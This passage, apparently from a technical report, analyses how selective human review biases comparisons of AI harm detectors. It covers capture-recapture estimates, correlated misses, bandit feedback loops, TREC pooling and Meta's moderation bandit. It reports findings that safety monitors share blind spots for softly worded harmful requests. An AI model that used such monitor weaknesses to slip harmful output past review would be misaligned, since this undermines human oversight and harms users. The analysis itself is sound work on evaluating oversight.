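where *p* is the precision and *q* is the share of reviewed unflagged outputs that turn out to be harmful. In Alonzo's example, *q* is 2/83. Applied to all 830 negatives, it implies 20 missed cases, and recall comes out at 80/100, as it should.

The correction can be large. Alonzo applies it to a study of 487 emergency-room patients with chest pain who took a stress test for heart disease. Only 78 had the definitive examination, including 62.5% of those who tested positive and 6.9% of those who tested negative. The correction lowered the estimated recall from 74.1% to 24.0%.

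Begg and Greenes assume that, among patients with the same test result, nothing else related to the disease affects whom doctors choose to verify. If doctors chose the patients with the worst symptoms, the corrected figure could also be wrong. An operator whose reviewers read only flagged outputs has a more basic problem, because it has no value for *q* unless it reviews at least a sample of unflagged outputs. Without that sample, it can only list all the values that fit the data, a set that Kosinski and Barnhart call the *test ignorance region*. The limits of 67% for A and 89% for B are the upper ends of such ranges.

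Machine-learning researchers use the term *selective labels* for a similar problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, use bail as an example. A court can see whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases that person. The released defendants are the ones judges considered safe, so a model trained on them may be wrong about the others. Here a detector's flag corresponds to the judge's decision to release.

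Many statistical corrections require *positivity*, meaning that every kind of case that matters to the estimate has some chance of being labeled. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels, because the cases that experts find easiest to rule out never get labeled. They propose trusting the experts where they consistently agree and filling in the missing labels accordingly. That may be sensible for experienced professionals, but an operator that treated every output passed by both A and B as harmless would be assuming that the detectors never miss the same harmful output, and would conclude that their recalls are 67% and 89%.

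### Estimating the misses from the overlap

A method from ecology appears to offer a solution. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by catching and marking some, putting them back, and catching a second batch. In an illustration from *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a survey of ways to estimate how complete a database is, 7 fish are marked in the first catch, and 40% of the second catch have marks. This suggests that the 7 fish are about 40% of the population, which would then be about 17, close to the 18 fish actually in the illustrated pond.

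This is called *capture–recapture*, and Böhning and Patilea (2008), in *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, adapt it to the situation in which disease status is available only for people who test positive. For detectors, the basic version estimates the number of harmful outputs as

A's catches × B's catches / shared catches = 600 × 800 / 500 = 960.

That estimate is close to the true 1,000, and it puts A's recall at 62.5% and B's at 83%. But the method assumes that the detectors' misses are independent, meaning that A is no more likely to miss a harmful output when B has missed it. If the detectors shared 580 catches instead of 500, the estimate would fall to 828, and B's estimated recall would be 97% even though it actually catches 80% of harmful outputs. The reviewed flags would not reveal the error, because a large overlap can mean either that the detectors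 find nearly all harmful outputs or that they find the same easy ones.

How far off the estimate is depends on the correlation between the misses, written ρ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for two kinds of error, which for misses reads

P(both miss) = *m*_A × *m*_B + ρ × √(*m*_A(1 − *m*_A) × *m*_B(1 − *m*_B)),

where *m*_A and *m*_B are the detectors' miss rates, here 0.4 and 0.2. With ρ = 0, the detectors would both miss 80 of the 1,000 harmful outputs. The original example, in which they both miss 100, corresponds to a ρ of about 0.1, and the overlap of 580 to about 0.5.

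Gorbett and colleagues measured such correlations for 15 language models that judged whether factual claims were true. With one type of probe on the models' internal activations, the average ρ was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. If A and B were correlated this strongly, capture–recapture would estimate 872 harmful outputs at the first value and 904 at the second. These numbers may not carry over to detecting harm, which is a different task. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that models make correlated errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

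*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Karne tested seven detectors on harmful requests worded with varying degrees of explicitness. The most important requests for safety were the 344 that the target model refused when the wording was blunt but answered when it was softer. With all detectors held to the same false-alarm limit, 15 of the 21 pairs had more of these requests missed by both detectors than they would have if the misses were independent. Karne attributes this to the detectors treating explicit wording as a sign of harm, so that they tend to miss the same indirect requests.

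Karne knew in advance that all 344 requests were harmful, so the capture–recapture estimate can be checked against the true count. At their own thresholds, the classifier WildGuard caught 167 requests and the classifier Qwen3Guard caught 99, including 88 that WildGuard also caught. From these counts, the formula gives an estimate of about 190 harmful requests, which would put WildGuard's recall at 89% when it was really 49%. An operator who knew ρ could correct the estimate, but calculating ρ requires knowing how many harmful outputs both detectors missed.

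## How does reviewing the highest scores first change which detector wins?

Comparing A and B by relative cost worked because reviewers read every flag from both detectors, 1,998 outputs a day in the running example. An operator with fewer reviewers must prioritise, often by reviewing the highest scores first. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes an anti-money-laundering team whose planners put the alerts with the highest risk scores first so that suspicious activity reports go out sooner.

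### The top of the queue

Suppose the operator has capacity for 500 reviews a day. Each day a bandit algorithm picks one detector, and reviewers read its 500 highest-scoring flags. The reward is still 10 points per confirmed catch and −1 per false alarm. Say A's top 500 flags contain 450 harmful outputs and B's contain 400.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per day | 798 | 1,790 |
| Reward from the 500 flags that reviewers read | 4,450 | 3,900 |
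| Value of the flags that nobody reads | 1,352 | 3,110 |
| True saving from all flags | 5,802 | 7,010 |

The algorithm observes only the reward from reviewed flags, which is 550 a day higher for A, so it settles on A. B is better by 1,208 when unreviewed flags are included. Of B's unreviewed flags, 31% are harmful, compared with 50% of A's, but B has more than four times as many unreviewed flags.

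More days of data don't correct the error. If each detector's daily reward has a standard deviation of 1,000, then after two days on each detector, a 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from −1,410 to 2,510, which includes the true value of −1,208. After 100 days on each, it runs from about 270 to 830, and the operator is confident in the wrong detector. Unlike the bias from adaptive sampling, this error would be just as large if the operator alternated between A and B on a fixed schedule.

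The operator's view of how bad a miss is also stops mattering. When both detectors fill the queue,

reward = 10 × catches − (500 − catches) = 11 × catches − 500,

so the detector with more harmful outputs in its top 500 always wins. If a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula would be 101 × catches − 500 and A would still win, even though the case for B would be much stronger.

A few extra reviewers would not change the result. If B's other 400 catches are spread evenly among its remaining flags, A earns the higher reward at every capacity from 500 to about 1,290 reviews a day.

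Checking calibration doesn't expose the problem either. A detector is *calibrated* if, for example, 90% of the outputs it scores 0.9 are harmful. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) uses simulations to study medical models with missing labels. When only observed features affect which cases get labels, calibration estimates from the labelled cases remain consistent, but estimates of how well the model separates the two classes can be biased. A and B could therefore both pass a calibration check on their reviewed flags, and the operator still wouldn't know which one catches more harmful outputs.

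Reviewed flags also make harm look more common than it is. *Carbon Filter* (2024), which describes a system for sorting security alerts, includes one set of analysts' labels in which 1.4% of alerts were malicious. That fell to 0.15% after the developers corrected for selective sampling. An operator that mistook an uncorrected rate for the true prevalence would underestimate how many extra false alarms B raises for each extra catch.

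### When the top of the queue is what counts

Whether A is the wrong choice depends on what a flag does. If every flag automatically blocks an output, the flags from B that no one reviews still stop 400 harmful outputs a day, so a reward that ignores them is wrong.

But if only a reviewer can stop a harmful output, a flag that nobody reads has no effect. In that case, A prevents 450 harmful outputs a day and B prevents 400. The total loss from misses and false alarms is 5,550 for A and 6,100 for B. The difference of 550 matches the one the bandit observed, so A is the right choice.

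*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, recommends judging fraud classifiers by the cards they rank highest, because investigators in the system it describes can check only a limited number of cards a day. The investigators call the cardholders and block any card that a fraudster has used. The paper suggests measuring the share of checked cards that turn out to be compromised. For comparisons after the fact, it divides this share by the highest share possible that day. If investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of the 50 compromised ones, the score is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

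A's advantage depends on the number of reviewers. With 1,500 reviews a day, and assuming B's remaining catches are evenly spread, reviewers would save 6,311 by acting on B's flags and 5,802 by acting on A's. An operator that hires more reviewers should therefore compare its detectors again.

The value of a catch also depends on when it is reviewed. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) considers social media posts that do more harm as more people view them. A post keeps collecting views while it waits for review, so a reviewer can prevent only the harm that remains. Giving ten points for every catch would therefore overrate a detector whose top flags are mostly old posts. With AI agents, the harm may be done before anyone reviews the case. OpenAI sends its higher-severity alerts to people within 30 minutes, which could be soon enough to stop a long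 task but not to undo a deletion.

Some systems combine automatic blocking with review. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, describes fraud teams that approve low-scoring payments, block high-scoring ones and send those in between to analysts. Reviewers' verdicts in such a system leave out the detector's most confident flags, so precision calculated from them will usually be too low. A detector that gives harmful outputs very high scores gets no credit for them, because the system blocks them before review.

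### Judging a new detector by the old one's labels

Before giving a new detector any traffic, an operator may want to test it on existing reviewer verdicts. Suppose A is the incumbent, and reviewers have read all 798 of its flags from one day and found 600 harmful outputs. A's recall on this set is 100% because the set contains only outputs that A flagged. B flags 500 of the 600, so its measured recall is 83%. The true recalls are 60% for A and 80% for B.

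Another 1,200 of B's flags have no verdict. If the operator assumes that unreviewed outputs are harmless, B's 300 new catches among them count as false alarms. The outcome then depends on which detector was there first:

| Whose flags reviewers read | A's measured recall | B's measured recall | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's only | 100% | 83% | 5,802 | 3,710 |
| B's only | 63% | 100% | 4,702 | 7,010 |
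| Both | 67% | 89% | 5,802 | 7,010 |

When A is the incumbent, A appears better by 2,092 a day, which is the earlier worst case for B. When B is the incumbent, B correctly comes out ahead, but its lead appears to be 2,308 a day instead of 1,208.

Treating unreviewed cases as harmless is normal practice in card fraud detection. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues explain that unreported payments count as genuine after a certain number of days. This is more reasonable for payments than for AI misuse, because cardholders can dispute payments they didn't make, which reveals some missed fraud. Someone who gets an AI model's help with a weapon has no reason to report it.

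The same assumption affects tests of search systems. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) treated documents as irrelevant if only one family of systems had found them, which put 19 pairs of systems in the wrong order across three datasets. Judging the new documents whenever a system joined the comparison removed all 19 errors. A fourth dataset had no such errors, probably because the systems' results overlapped more.

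Leaving unreviewed outputs out of the calculation is a milder mistake, but it still favours A. B's reviewed flags contain 500 catches and 90 false alarms, which gives B a reward of 4,910 against A's 5,802. B's precision appears to be 85%, higher than A's 75%, but its true precision is 45%.

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) prove a related result in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, using lending as an example. If a bank's fixed rule rejects a group of applicants worth accepting, at least one of the rules that look best on the bank's loan records is worse than the truly best rule. The records contain no repayments from the rejected group, so a new rule that also rejects them has the same measured profit as one that accepts them. Similarly, a detector that made only the 500 catches and 90 false alarms that B shares with A would tie with B, despite missing B's 300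 new catches.

### Verdicts that come late or never

The bias from reviewing the highest scores first fades if reviewers eventually read every flag. Suppose each detector runs for a single day, and reviewers then work through each detector's flags from the highest score down, at 500 a day. Suppose also that B's later catches are again evenly spread.

| Days of review | A's reward so far | B's reward so far |
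|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,450 | 3,900 |
| 2 | 5,802 | 5,105 |
| 3 | 5,802 | 6,311 |
| 4 | 5,802 | 7,010 |

An operator that decides after two days picks A, and one that waits another day picks B.

When the detectors run continuously, the backlog never clears. A adds 298 unread flags to the queue each day it is used, and B adds 1,290. After 30 days of B, the queue holds 38,700 flags, or 77 days of work. New high-scoring flags keep going ahead of old low-scoring ones, which may never get a verdict. If reviewers instead read flags in order of arrival, verdicts would come with growing delays but would cover a more representative sample of what the detector flags.

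Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, explain that delayed labels only make an estimate lag if neither the delay nor the choice of cases depends on the model or the true label. If either does, the estimate can be biased, though some measures are affected more than others. In one simulated run, positive cases got their labels after 60 steps and negative ones after 5. Recall was 0.859 on the labelled cases, against 0.711 with all labels available. But over 200 runs with similar delays, the average error in recall was only −0.003. This is plausible, since recall depends only on the positives, which were all delayed by about the same amount. Precision is more vulnerable because it combines late positives with early negatives, which can make it look too low at first. Reviewing the highest scores first makes it look too high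 instead, since harmful outputs tend to come first. A's measured precision starts at 90% and falls to 75% as reviewers finish, while B's falls from 80% to 45%.

*Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021) studies delays of this kind and points out that if rewards of 0 arrive sooner than rewards of 1, the observed average is too low. Its algorithm calculates an arm's upper limit by giving every missing reward the highest possible value, and the lower limit by giving each the lowest. Treating the unread flags this way after one day of review puts A's saving between 4,152 and 7,430 and B's between 2,610 and 16,800. The ranges overlap, so the algorithm would keep both detectors instead of settling on A.

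*Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays* (Han, 2026) proves a regret bound that holds even when some rewards never arrive. With a gap of 0.2 between two arms, the bound requires slightly more than 80% of the worse arm's rewards to arrive eventually. If reviewers never reach the low-scoring flags, this condition may not be met.

Waiting also has a drawback, because old verdicts describe old traffic. Deng proves that those verdicts can't guarantee anything about today's error rate without some assumption about how the traffic changes. The same past evidence could exist whether all the payments the system approves today are genuine or all are fraudulent.

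### How the chosen detector decides the next labels

An operator that compares detectors on its stored verdicts can keep choosing the detector it already uses. While detector A is in use, reviewers confirm A's catches and the operator adds them to its test set. On that set, A's recall is 100% and B's is 83%, so the operator keeps A. After ten days the set holds 6,000 confirmed catches, and both recalls are unchanged.

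A bandit algorithm does try B sometimes, but a few days may not be enough if the operator pools all the verdicts. Suppose reviewers read every flag of the detector in charge, and that A has been in charge on 95 of 100 days. The pool then contains 61,000 harmful outputs, of which A flags 98% and B flags 84%. If *a* is the share of days with A in charge, the daily average of pooled catches is

500 + 100*a* for A and 800 − 300*a* for B.

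Detector A looks better whenever *a* is above 75%. Two operators with identical traffic could therefore end up with different detectors because they started with different ones. UCB1 avoids this error by averaging each detector's rewards only over the days when that detector was in use, but reviewing the highest scores first still biases it when reviewers can't read every flag.

Retraining can strengthen the loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) describes software that predicts where crime will happen. Police find incidents only in the neighbourhoods they patrol, and those incidents become data for the next prediction. A detector that learns from verdicts on its own flags would likewise get no examples of the harmful outputs it misses.

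Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) study this problem for insurance claims in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*. In their simulations, an insurer that always investigates the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud may never learn the correct model. Picking claims at random, with higher chances for more suspicious ones, appears to work. Revelas and colleagues prove that the usual statistical updating remains correct if the choice of claims depends only on past data. The difficulty seems to be that the most suspicious claims contain too little information about the others. Investigators may resist random selection, though. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect them to ignore requests to check probably genuine payments just for the information, because each of these checks would replace a check of a risky payment.

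Even an algorithm designed to explore can get stuck when reviewers are scarce. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a platform where posts wait for review, so the algorithm's choices affect how long verdicts take. In one example, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful. The algorithm starts with accurate information about how harmful text posts tend to be, but has to learn this for videos. It uses optimistic estimates, as UCB1 does, to decide which posts enter the queue.

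Texts stay in view 96 times as long as videos, so the algorithm queues many more of them. Reviewers always take the next post from the type with more posts waiting, which is always text. Lykouris and Weng prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2/*T*, reviewers read no videos in *T* rounds. The algorithm therefore has no evidence against videos and leaves them all up. Optimism fails here because it can add videos to the queue, but reviewers still read only texts. Lykouris and Weng solve this with a separate queue for one uncertain post at a time, which reviewers must read first.

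For detectors, the direction of the error depends on the review rule and how the operator calculates the reward. In the table, the standard reward is 10 points per catch minus 1 point per false alarm.

| Review rule | Reward | Direction of bias | Does it fade with time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read every flag from both detectors | Standard | None in the comparison | Not applicable |
| Highest 500 scores first; flags block automatically | Standard, on reviewed flags | Towards the detector with the more precise top flags, here A | No |
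| Highest 500 scores first; only reviewers stop harm | Standard, on reviewed flags | None at this capacity | Not applicable |
| One-day trial, then highest scores first until reviewers finish | Standard, on verdicts so far | Towards A at first | Yes, by the third day in the example |
| Borderline scores only; top scores block without review | Standard, on reviewed flags | Against a detector that gives harmful outputs very high scores | No |
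| Incumbent's flags only | Standard, with unreviewed outputs counted as harmless | Towards the incumbent | No |
| Incumbent's flags only | Standard, without unreviewed outputs | Towards the incumbent, although the newcomer's precision can look too high | No |
| All flags of whichever detector is in charge | Recall on pooled verdicts | Towards a detector that is in charge on nearly all days | Only if the other detector gets many more days |

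## Has this bias appeared in working systems?

Bandit algorithms have chosen what people review in at least two working systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used one to build a test for search engines, and Meta used one to rank social media posts for its moderators. NIST measured how far the bandit's choices distorted the comparison of search engines. No one seems to have published a similar measurement for Meta's system, but its equations show how similar distortion could arise.

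### A bandit that chose what judges read

At NIST's Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), research teams test their search systems on the same documents and topics, and human judges decide which documents are relevant to each topic. Otero, Parapar and Ferro explain in *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (2023) that the judges can't read everything and that a random sample would contain almost no relevant documents. TREC has traditionally used *pooling*, in which judges read the top documents from every system and the rest count as irrelevant. This is like reviewing the outputs each detector scores highest and treating the rest as harmless.

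To reduce the number of judgments that pooling requires, *Cost-effective construction of Information Retrieval test collections* (Losada, Parapar and Barreiro, 2018) treats each search system's ranked list as an arm. To play an arm, a judge reads the highest-ranked unjudged document on that list. The reward is 1 if the document is relevant and 0 if it isn't, so the algorithm learns which lists supply relevant documents and takes more from those. In simulations on older collections, one algorithm of this kind needed fewer judgments than any competing method and still produced much the same ranking of the search systems as the full set of judgments.

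The organisers of TREC's 2017 Common Core track ran their own checks, reached the same conclusion and adopted a version called MaxMean. This greedy rule always picks the list with the highest estimated chance of supplying a relevant document.

One aim of the track, according to TREC's *Proceedings* (2017), was to find a way to build test collections without the drawbacks of pooling to a fixed depth. The documents were about 1.8 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007. *On Building Fair and Reusable Test Collections using Bandit Techniques* (Voorhees, 2018) reports that the finished collection has 50 topics and 30,030 judgments. That is about 600 judgments per topic, or one for roughly every 3,000 possible topic-article pairs.

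Working with real judges raised problems that the simulations had not. Judges may change their early verdicts as they learn a topic. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (2022) reports that each judge therefore began with the top ten documents from every list before MaxMean was used to select documents. The organisers also had to divide the judging budget among topics before they knew how many relevant documents each topic had. Several judges shared a budget but worked at different speeds, and the right time to stop on each topic depended on what they found.

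The collection turned out worse than NIST had hoped. Only one team's systems had found a large share of the known relevant documents, which suggests that a new system would find relevant documents that no one had judged. For 21 of the 50 topics, more than a third of the judged documents were relevant, so the judges had probably stopped with many still to find.

A high share of relevant documents isn't always a bad sign, though. In TREC's later collection of COVID-19 papers, almost three quarters of the judged documents were relevant for some topics, yet stability tests found no problem, according to Voorhees's *Building Reusable Test Collections*. For some of those topics, judges had read about 1% of the collection, a very large share for a test of this kind.

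### Voorhees's fairness test

Voorhees calls a collection *reusable* if it is fair to systems that played no part in building it. She attributes the 2017 collection's poor reusability to a lack of judgments. But she also tested whether a bandit could be unfair to the systems that did take part, which it uses as arms.

The test compared two ways of selecting documents to judge, each with an average of 300 judgments per topic. In one, MaxMean selected the documents. The other drew a random sample, with different probabilities for different ranks. Voorhees then ranked the search systems using each set of judgments and compared both rankings with the one from the full collection.

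| Documents chosen by | Kendall's τ, average precision | Largest fall in rank | Kendall's τ, precision at 10 | Largest fall in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMean | 0.980 | 2 places | 0.937 | 11 places |
| Random sampling | 0.961 | 7 places | 0.999 | 1 place |

Kendall's τ equals 1 when two rankings are identical, and (1 − τ)/2 is the share of pairs that they put in opposite order. *Precision at 10* is the share of a system's first ten results that are relevant, while *average precision* depends on the positions of relevant documents throughout the list. On precision at 10, MaxMean put about 3% of the pairs in the wrong order, and random sampling about 0.05%. On average precision, MaxMean got 1% of pairs wrong, and random sampling about 2%. So a bandit's choices don't necessarily distort every measure, and a random sample isn't always more accurate.

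A few missing judgments can change precision at 10 a lot. Suppose all of a system's first ten results are relevant, but judges have read only six of them. The other four count as irrelevant, and the system scores 0.6 instead of 1. Random sampling probably did so well on this measure because it included nearly all of the top-ranked documents.

Topic 389 illustrates how a bandit can leave such gaps. It has 324 known relevant documents, more than the average budget of 300 judgments. One system had 98 relevant documents in its top 100, so MaxMean received a reward for almost every document judged from that list, which favored choosing the list again. A third of the relevant documents in the bandit's set came from this list. About 146 of the topic's relevant documents had each been found by only one team. Judges were unlikely to reach such a document unless MaxMean chose a list from the team that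 had found it, and any they didn't reach counted against that team.

Voorhees concludes that greedy bandits can be unfair when the budget is small relative to the number of relevant documents, a number nobody knows in advance. She also argues that the goal for a test collection should be an unbiased set of relevant documents rather than the largest possible set, although she adds that no one knows how to guarantee an unbiased set or prove that an existing one is unbiased.

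According to *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation*, the track organisers' overview mentions a closely related problem called *run bias*, where an evaluation underestimates systems that don't contribute many relevant documents early in their rankings. Detector B in the running example is at the same disadvantage when reviewers read only the top 500 flags, because half of its 800 catches come further down.

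However, TREC used its bandit, MaxMean, only to find relevant documents. NIST ranked the systems with a separate calculation, so it could change how it chose documents and keep the same measures of quality. By contrast, a bandit that chooses among detectors by counting confirmed catches uses that count both to allocate reviews and to measure quality, so a distorted count directly affects which detector it uses next.

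### Do later comparisons agree?

Otero and colleagues (2023) dispute the view that collections built with bandit methods can't be reused. They compared MaxMean and seven other judging methods on two older TREC collections by giving each method only part of the original judgments. They then checked which statistically significant differences between search systems still appeared.

The table compares MaxMean with pooling to a fixed depth, with the same number of judgments for each, and uses average precision to measure quality. A *false difference* is one that is significant with the reduced judgments but is not significant in the same direction with the full judgments.

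| Collection | Judgments per topic | Relevant documents per topic | τ, MaxMean | τ, fixed depth | False differences, MaxMean | False differences, fixed depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 5% | 7% |
| TREC-8 | 300 | 95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 3% | 4% |
| Deep Learning 2021 | 10 | 62 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 43% | 55% |
| Deep Learning 2021 | 30 | 62 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 24% | 33% |

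On TREC-8, MaxMean was also fair to systems that had not contributed to the pool. For 58 such systems, it reached a τ of 0.91 with 100 judgments per topic, compared with 0.82 for pooling. Otero and colleagues conclude that bandit methods are reusable after all, if the aim is to preserve significant differences.

The results on Deep Learning 2021 are much worse for every method. With ten judgments per topic, more than 40% of the significant differences that MaxMean produced were false. This fits Voorhees's warning about small budgets. On average, TREC-8 had at least as many judgments as relevant documents, while Deep Learning 2021 had at most half as many judgments as relevant documents. But the two collections also differ in other ways, so this is not a clean test of her explanation.

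Even here, MaxMean did better than pooling with the same budget. On both collections, no method found one system significantly better than another when the full judgments found it significantly worse. If these results carry over from search, an operator with few reviewers should worry more about small differences between detectors than about large ones.

The comparison also supports Voorhees's point that a method can find more relevant documents without ranking systems better. With 100 judgments per topic on TREC-8, an algorithm based on Hedge found 2,170 relevant documents and reproduced 915 of the 966 significant differences. A simpler method, Move-To-Front, stays with one list until a judge finds an irrelevant document there, then reconsiders which list to use. It found only 1,685 relevant documents but reproduced 929 of the differences.

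Lipani, Losada and colleagues, in *Fixed-Cost Pooling Strategies*, tested 22 judging methods, some of them bandits, on nine TREC collections. They found that the choice of method greatly affects how much judging an unbiased collection requires. *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017) describes another approach, which draws documents at random with known probabilities and corrects the scores for those probabilities, much as Exp3 does for its rewards.

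This bias is a particular problem for new kinds of search system. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) reports that, in the Common Core track, neural systems seemed more likely than traditional ones to find relevant documents that no other system had found. If such a system arrives after the judges have finished, those documents count as mistakes, which is the incumbent's advantage described in the previous section. In the tests reported in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, the penalty reached 0.055 on a quality scale from 0 to 1.

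TREC replaced MaxMean with Move-To-Front in 2018. In 2019 and 2020, its Deep Learning track used HiCAL, which learns from the verdicts so far and suggests the unjudged document most likely to be relevant. HiCAL could have had the same weakness as MaxMean on topics with many relevant documents. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020) explains that the organisers therefore dropped a topic if its estimated number of relevant documents was too close to its number of judgments, and kept topics where the ratio of the two was below 0.6. Voorhees considers the resulting collections fair and probably reusable, but says that the effect of dropping topics is unknown. An operator of safety detectors couldn't copy this rule, since it can't ignore a type of misuse just because it is common.

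### Meta's moderation bandit

Meta's system is more directly connected to detectors, because its bandit combines the scores of many harm classifiers. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. As of December 2021, about 15,000 people reviewed more than 2 million pieces of content a day. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month in 2023, according to Lykouris and Weng, so reviewers probably read about one post in a thousand.

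Meta calls its classifiers *risk models*. Some are machine-learning models trained on reviewers' past verdicts, and others are simple rules that match certain phrases. Each detects a particular type of violation, such as nudity or hate speech. The company removes the clearest violations automatically, and the bandit ranks the remaining suspicious posts for review.

Avadhanula and colleagues use a *one-armed bandit*, in which the only choice for each post is whether to send it to a reviewer, so the risk models aren't the arms. If the algorithm pulls the arm, a reviewer assigns the post a severity, which is 0 for a harmless post and higher for worse violations. Otherwise, the post stays up and nobody learns whether it was harmful.

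Scores from different risk models aren't directly comparable, so the algorithm first rescales them. It divides each model's scores into bins and learns a multiplier for each bin:

calibrated score = multiplier × raw score.

This makes the calibration *piecewise linear*, meaning that it follows a straight line within each bin but can change slope between bins. If a model's scores around 0.9 are reliable and those around 0.5 are mostly false alarms, the higher bin gets a larger multiplier. The algorithm estimates each multiplier by linear regression on the reviewed posts:

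multiplier = Σ (raw score × severity) / Σ (raw score²).

It then adds a bonus for uncertainty, as UCB1 does:

bonus = σ × √(log(1/δ) / Σ (raw score²)),

where σ measures how much severities vary around the regression's predictions, and δ controls how cautious the bonus is. Both sums run over reviewed posts whose score from that model falls in that bin. A post's predicted severity is the highest of its optimistic scores:

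predicted severity = max over risk models of (multiplier + bonus) × raw score.

A post can therefore reach reviewers because a single specialist considers it dangerous, even if every other model gives it a low score.

Users keep changing how they break the rules, so old verdicts become less useful. The algorithm multiplies the weight of each verdict by a factor γ every hour. If γ were 0.99, a verdict would keep about 79% of its weight after a day. The algorithm updates its estimates every five minutes and discards data after a fixed period. This also lets it learn quickly about new risk models. When racist emoji comments about Black football players spread after the European Championship final in 2021, Meta added a rule to find them, and the bandit learned from reviews how reliable the rule was.

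### A 13% gain on reviewed posts

Meta measures the benefit of removing a post by its Integrity Value:

Integrity Value = (predicted future views + constant) × severity.

The constant gives a very harmful post some priority even when few people are likely to see it. Reviewers start with the posts whose estimated Integrity Value is changing fastest.

Between 9 and 20 August 2021, Meta compared the bandit with its existing system, WPIE, which used one general model for all types of violation. Reviewers handled 963,908 cases selected by the bandit and 1,184,526 selected by WPIE. With the same reviewer capacity, the bandit increased total Integrity Value by 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%). Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that WPIE would need about 780,000 more hours of review a year to match it.

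The true gain could therefore be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. The test also doesn't isolate the value of exploration, because the bandit had specialised risk models and more frequent updates as well. Before the test, Meta used a simulator based on 30 days of past data to choose this algorithm over Thompson sampling and to set δ and γ. A post's severity is known only after review, so the simulator presumably couldn't reward an algorithm for finding harmful posts that the old system had never sent for review.

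The total Integrity Value sums over only the posts sent to reviewers. This is a reasonable way to compare the two systems because an unreviewed post in the queue stays up under either one. The total harm cancels out of the comparison if both systems face similar traffic, as it does for detectors whose flags have no effect until someone reads them.

But Integrity Value doesn't measure how much harm remains. Suppose the bandit raises it from 100 to 113 units. If all the harmful posts together were worth 150 units, the remaining harm would fall from 50 to 37, or by 26%. If they were worth 10,000 units, it would fall from 9,900 to 9,887, or by about 0.1%. Meta would measure a 13% gain in both cases.

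The measure also omits posts that Meta removes automatically, so it excludes the most certain detections. The fraud systems that Deng describes have the same gap.

### Credit for another model's catch

Under the equations, a risk model can also get credit for harmful posts it missed. Avadhanula and colleagues don't report or test this effect, but it follows from how their formulas combine the maximum with the regression.

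When one risk model sends a post to a reviewer, the verdict updates every model's multiplier for the bin where that model's score fell. Each post gets a single severity number, whatever rule it broke. So if the nudity model sends a nude photo to a reviewer who removes it, a hate-speech model that gave the photo a low score gets a higher multiplier for low scores.

Suppose the hate-speech model gives a score of 0.1 to 10,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful with a severity of 1. The nudity model sends 100 of the 10,000 to reviewers, who find 80 harmful. The hate-speech model's multiplier for this bin becomes

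(80 × 0.1) / (100 × 0.1²) = 8,

which gives a calibrated score of 8 × 0.1 = 0.8. If reviewers had read all 10,000 posts, the multiplier would be 0.1 and the calibrated score 0.01. The algorithm now predicts a severity of at least 0.8 for each of the other 9,900 posts, although only 20 of them are harmful.

The regression goes wrong because it assumes its errors average out to zero among the reviewed posts, and they don't if another model has picked out the harmful ones for review.

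This mistake tends to correct itself. The inflated score sends more posts from the bin to reviewers, who find that most are harmless. After 900 more reviews, they would have found about two more harmful posts, and the calibrated score would have dropped to about 0.08. But those 900 reviews could have gone to more dangerous posts, and the nudity model's new catches keep raising the score.

An estimate that is too low can last longer. Reviewers see fast-spreading posts first, and these may be less harmful than slow-spreading posts with the same risk score. Suppose reviewers have read 1,000 fast-spreading posts from one bin and found 50 with a severity of 1, while 30% of the slow-spreading ones are that harmful. With δ at 5%, the bonus adds only about 0.01 to the calibrated score of 0.05. The slow-spreading posts get a predicted severity of 0.06 instead of 0.30, so reviewers seldom reach them.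 Discounting normally makes the bonus grow again in a neglected bin, but here new verdicts on fast-spreading posts keep it small.

These effects could differ in Meta's system because, for each risk model, the algorithm learns only from the posts with that model's highest scores. If the cutoff is strict, a verdict on the nude photo wouldn't affect the hate-speech model. Avadhanula and colleagues don't give the cutoff, and the same problem could still arise in the bins above it.

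They also write that a confirmed violation rewards "the underlying risk model", which may mean that only the model that sent the post for review gets credit. The equations contain no such restriction. If the production system has one, a model that gave a harmful post a low score would no longer get credit when another model catches it, but a good model would also get no credit for harmful posts that another model scored higher. The good model's multiplier would then depend on the cases where the other models gave lower scores, and could be too low.

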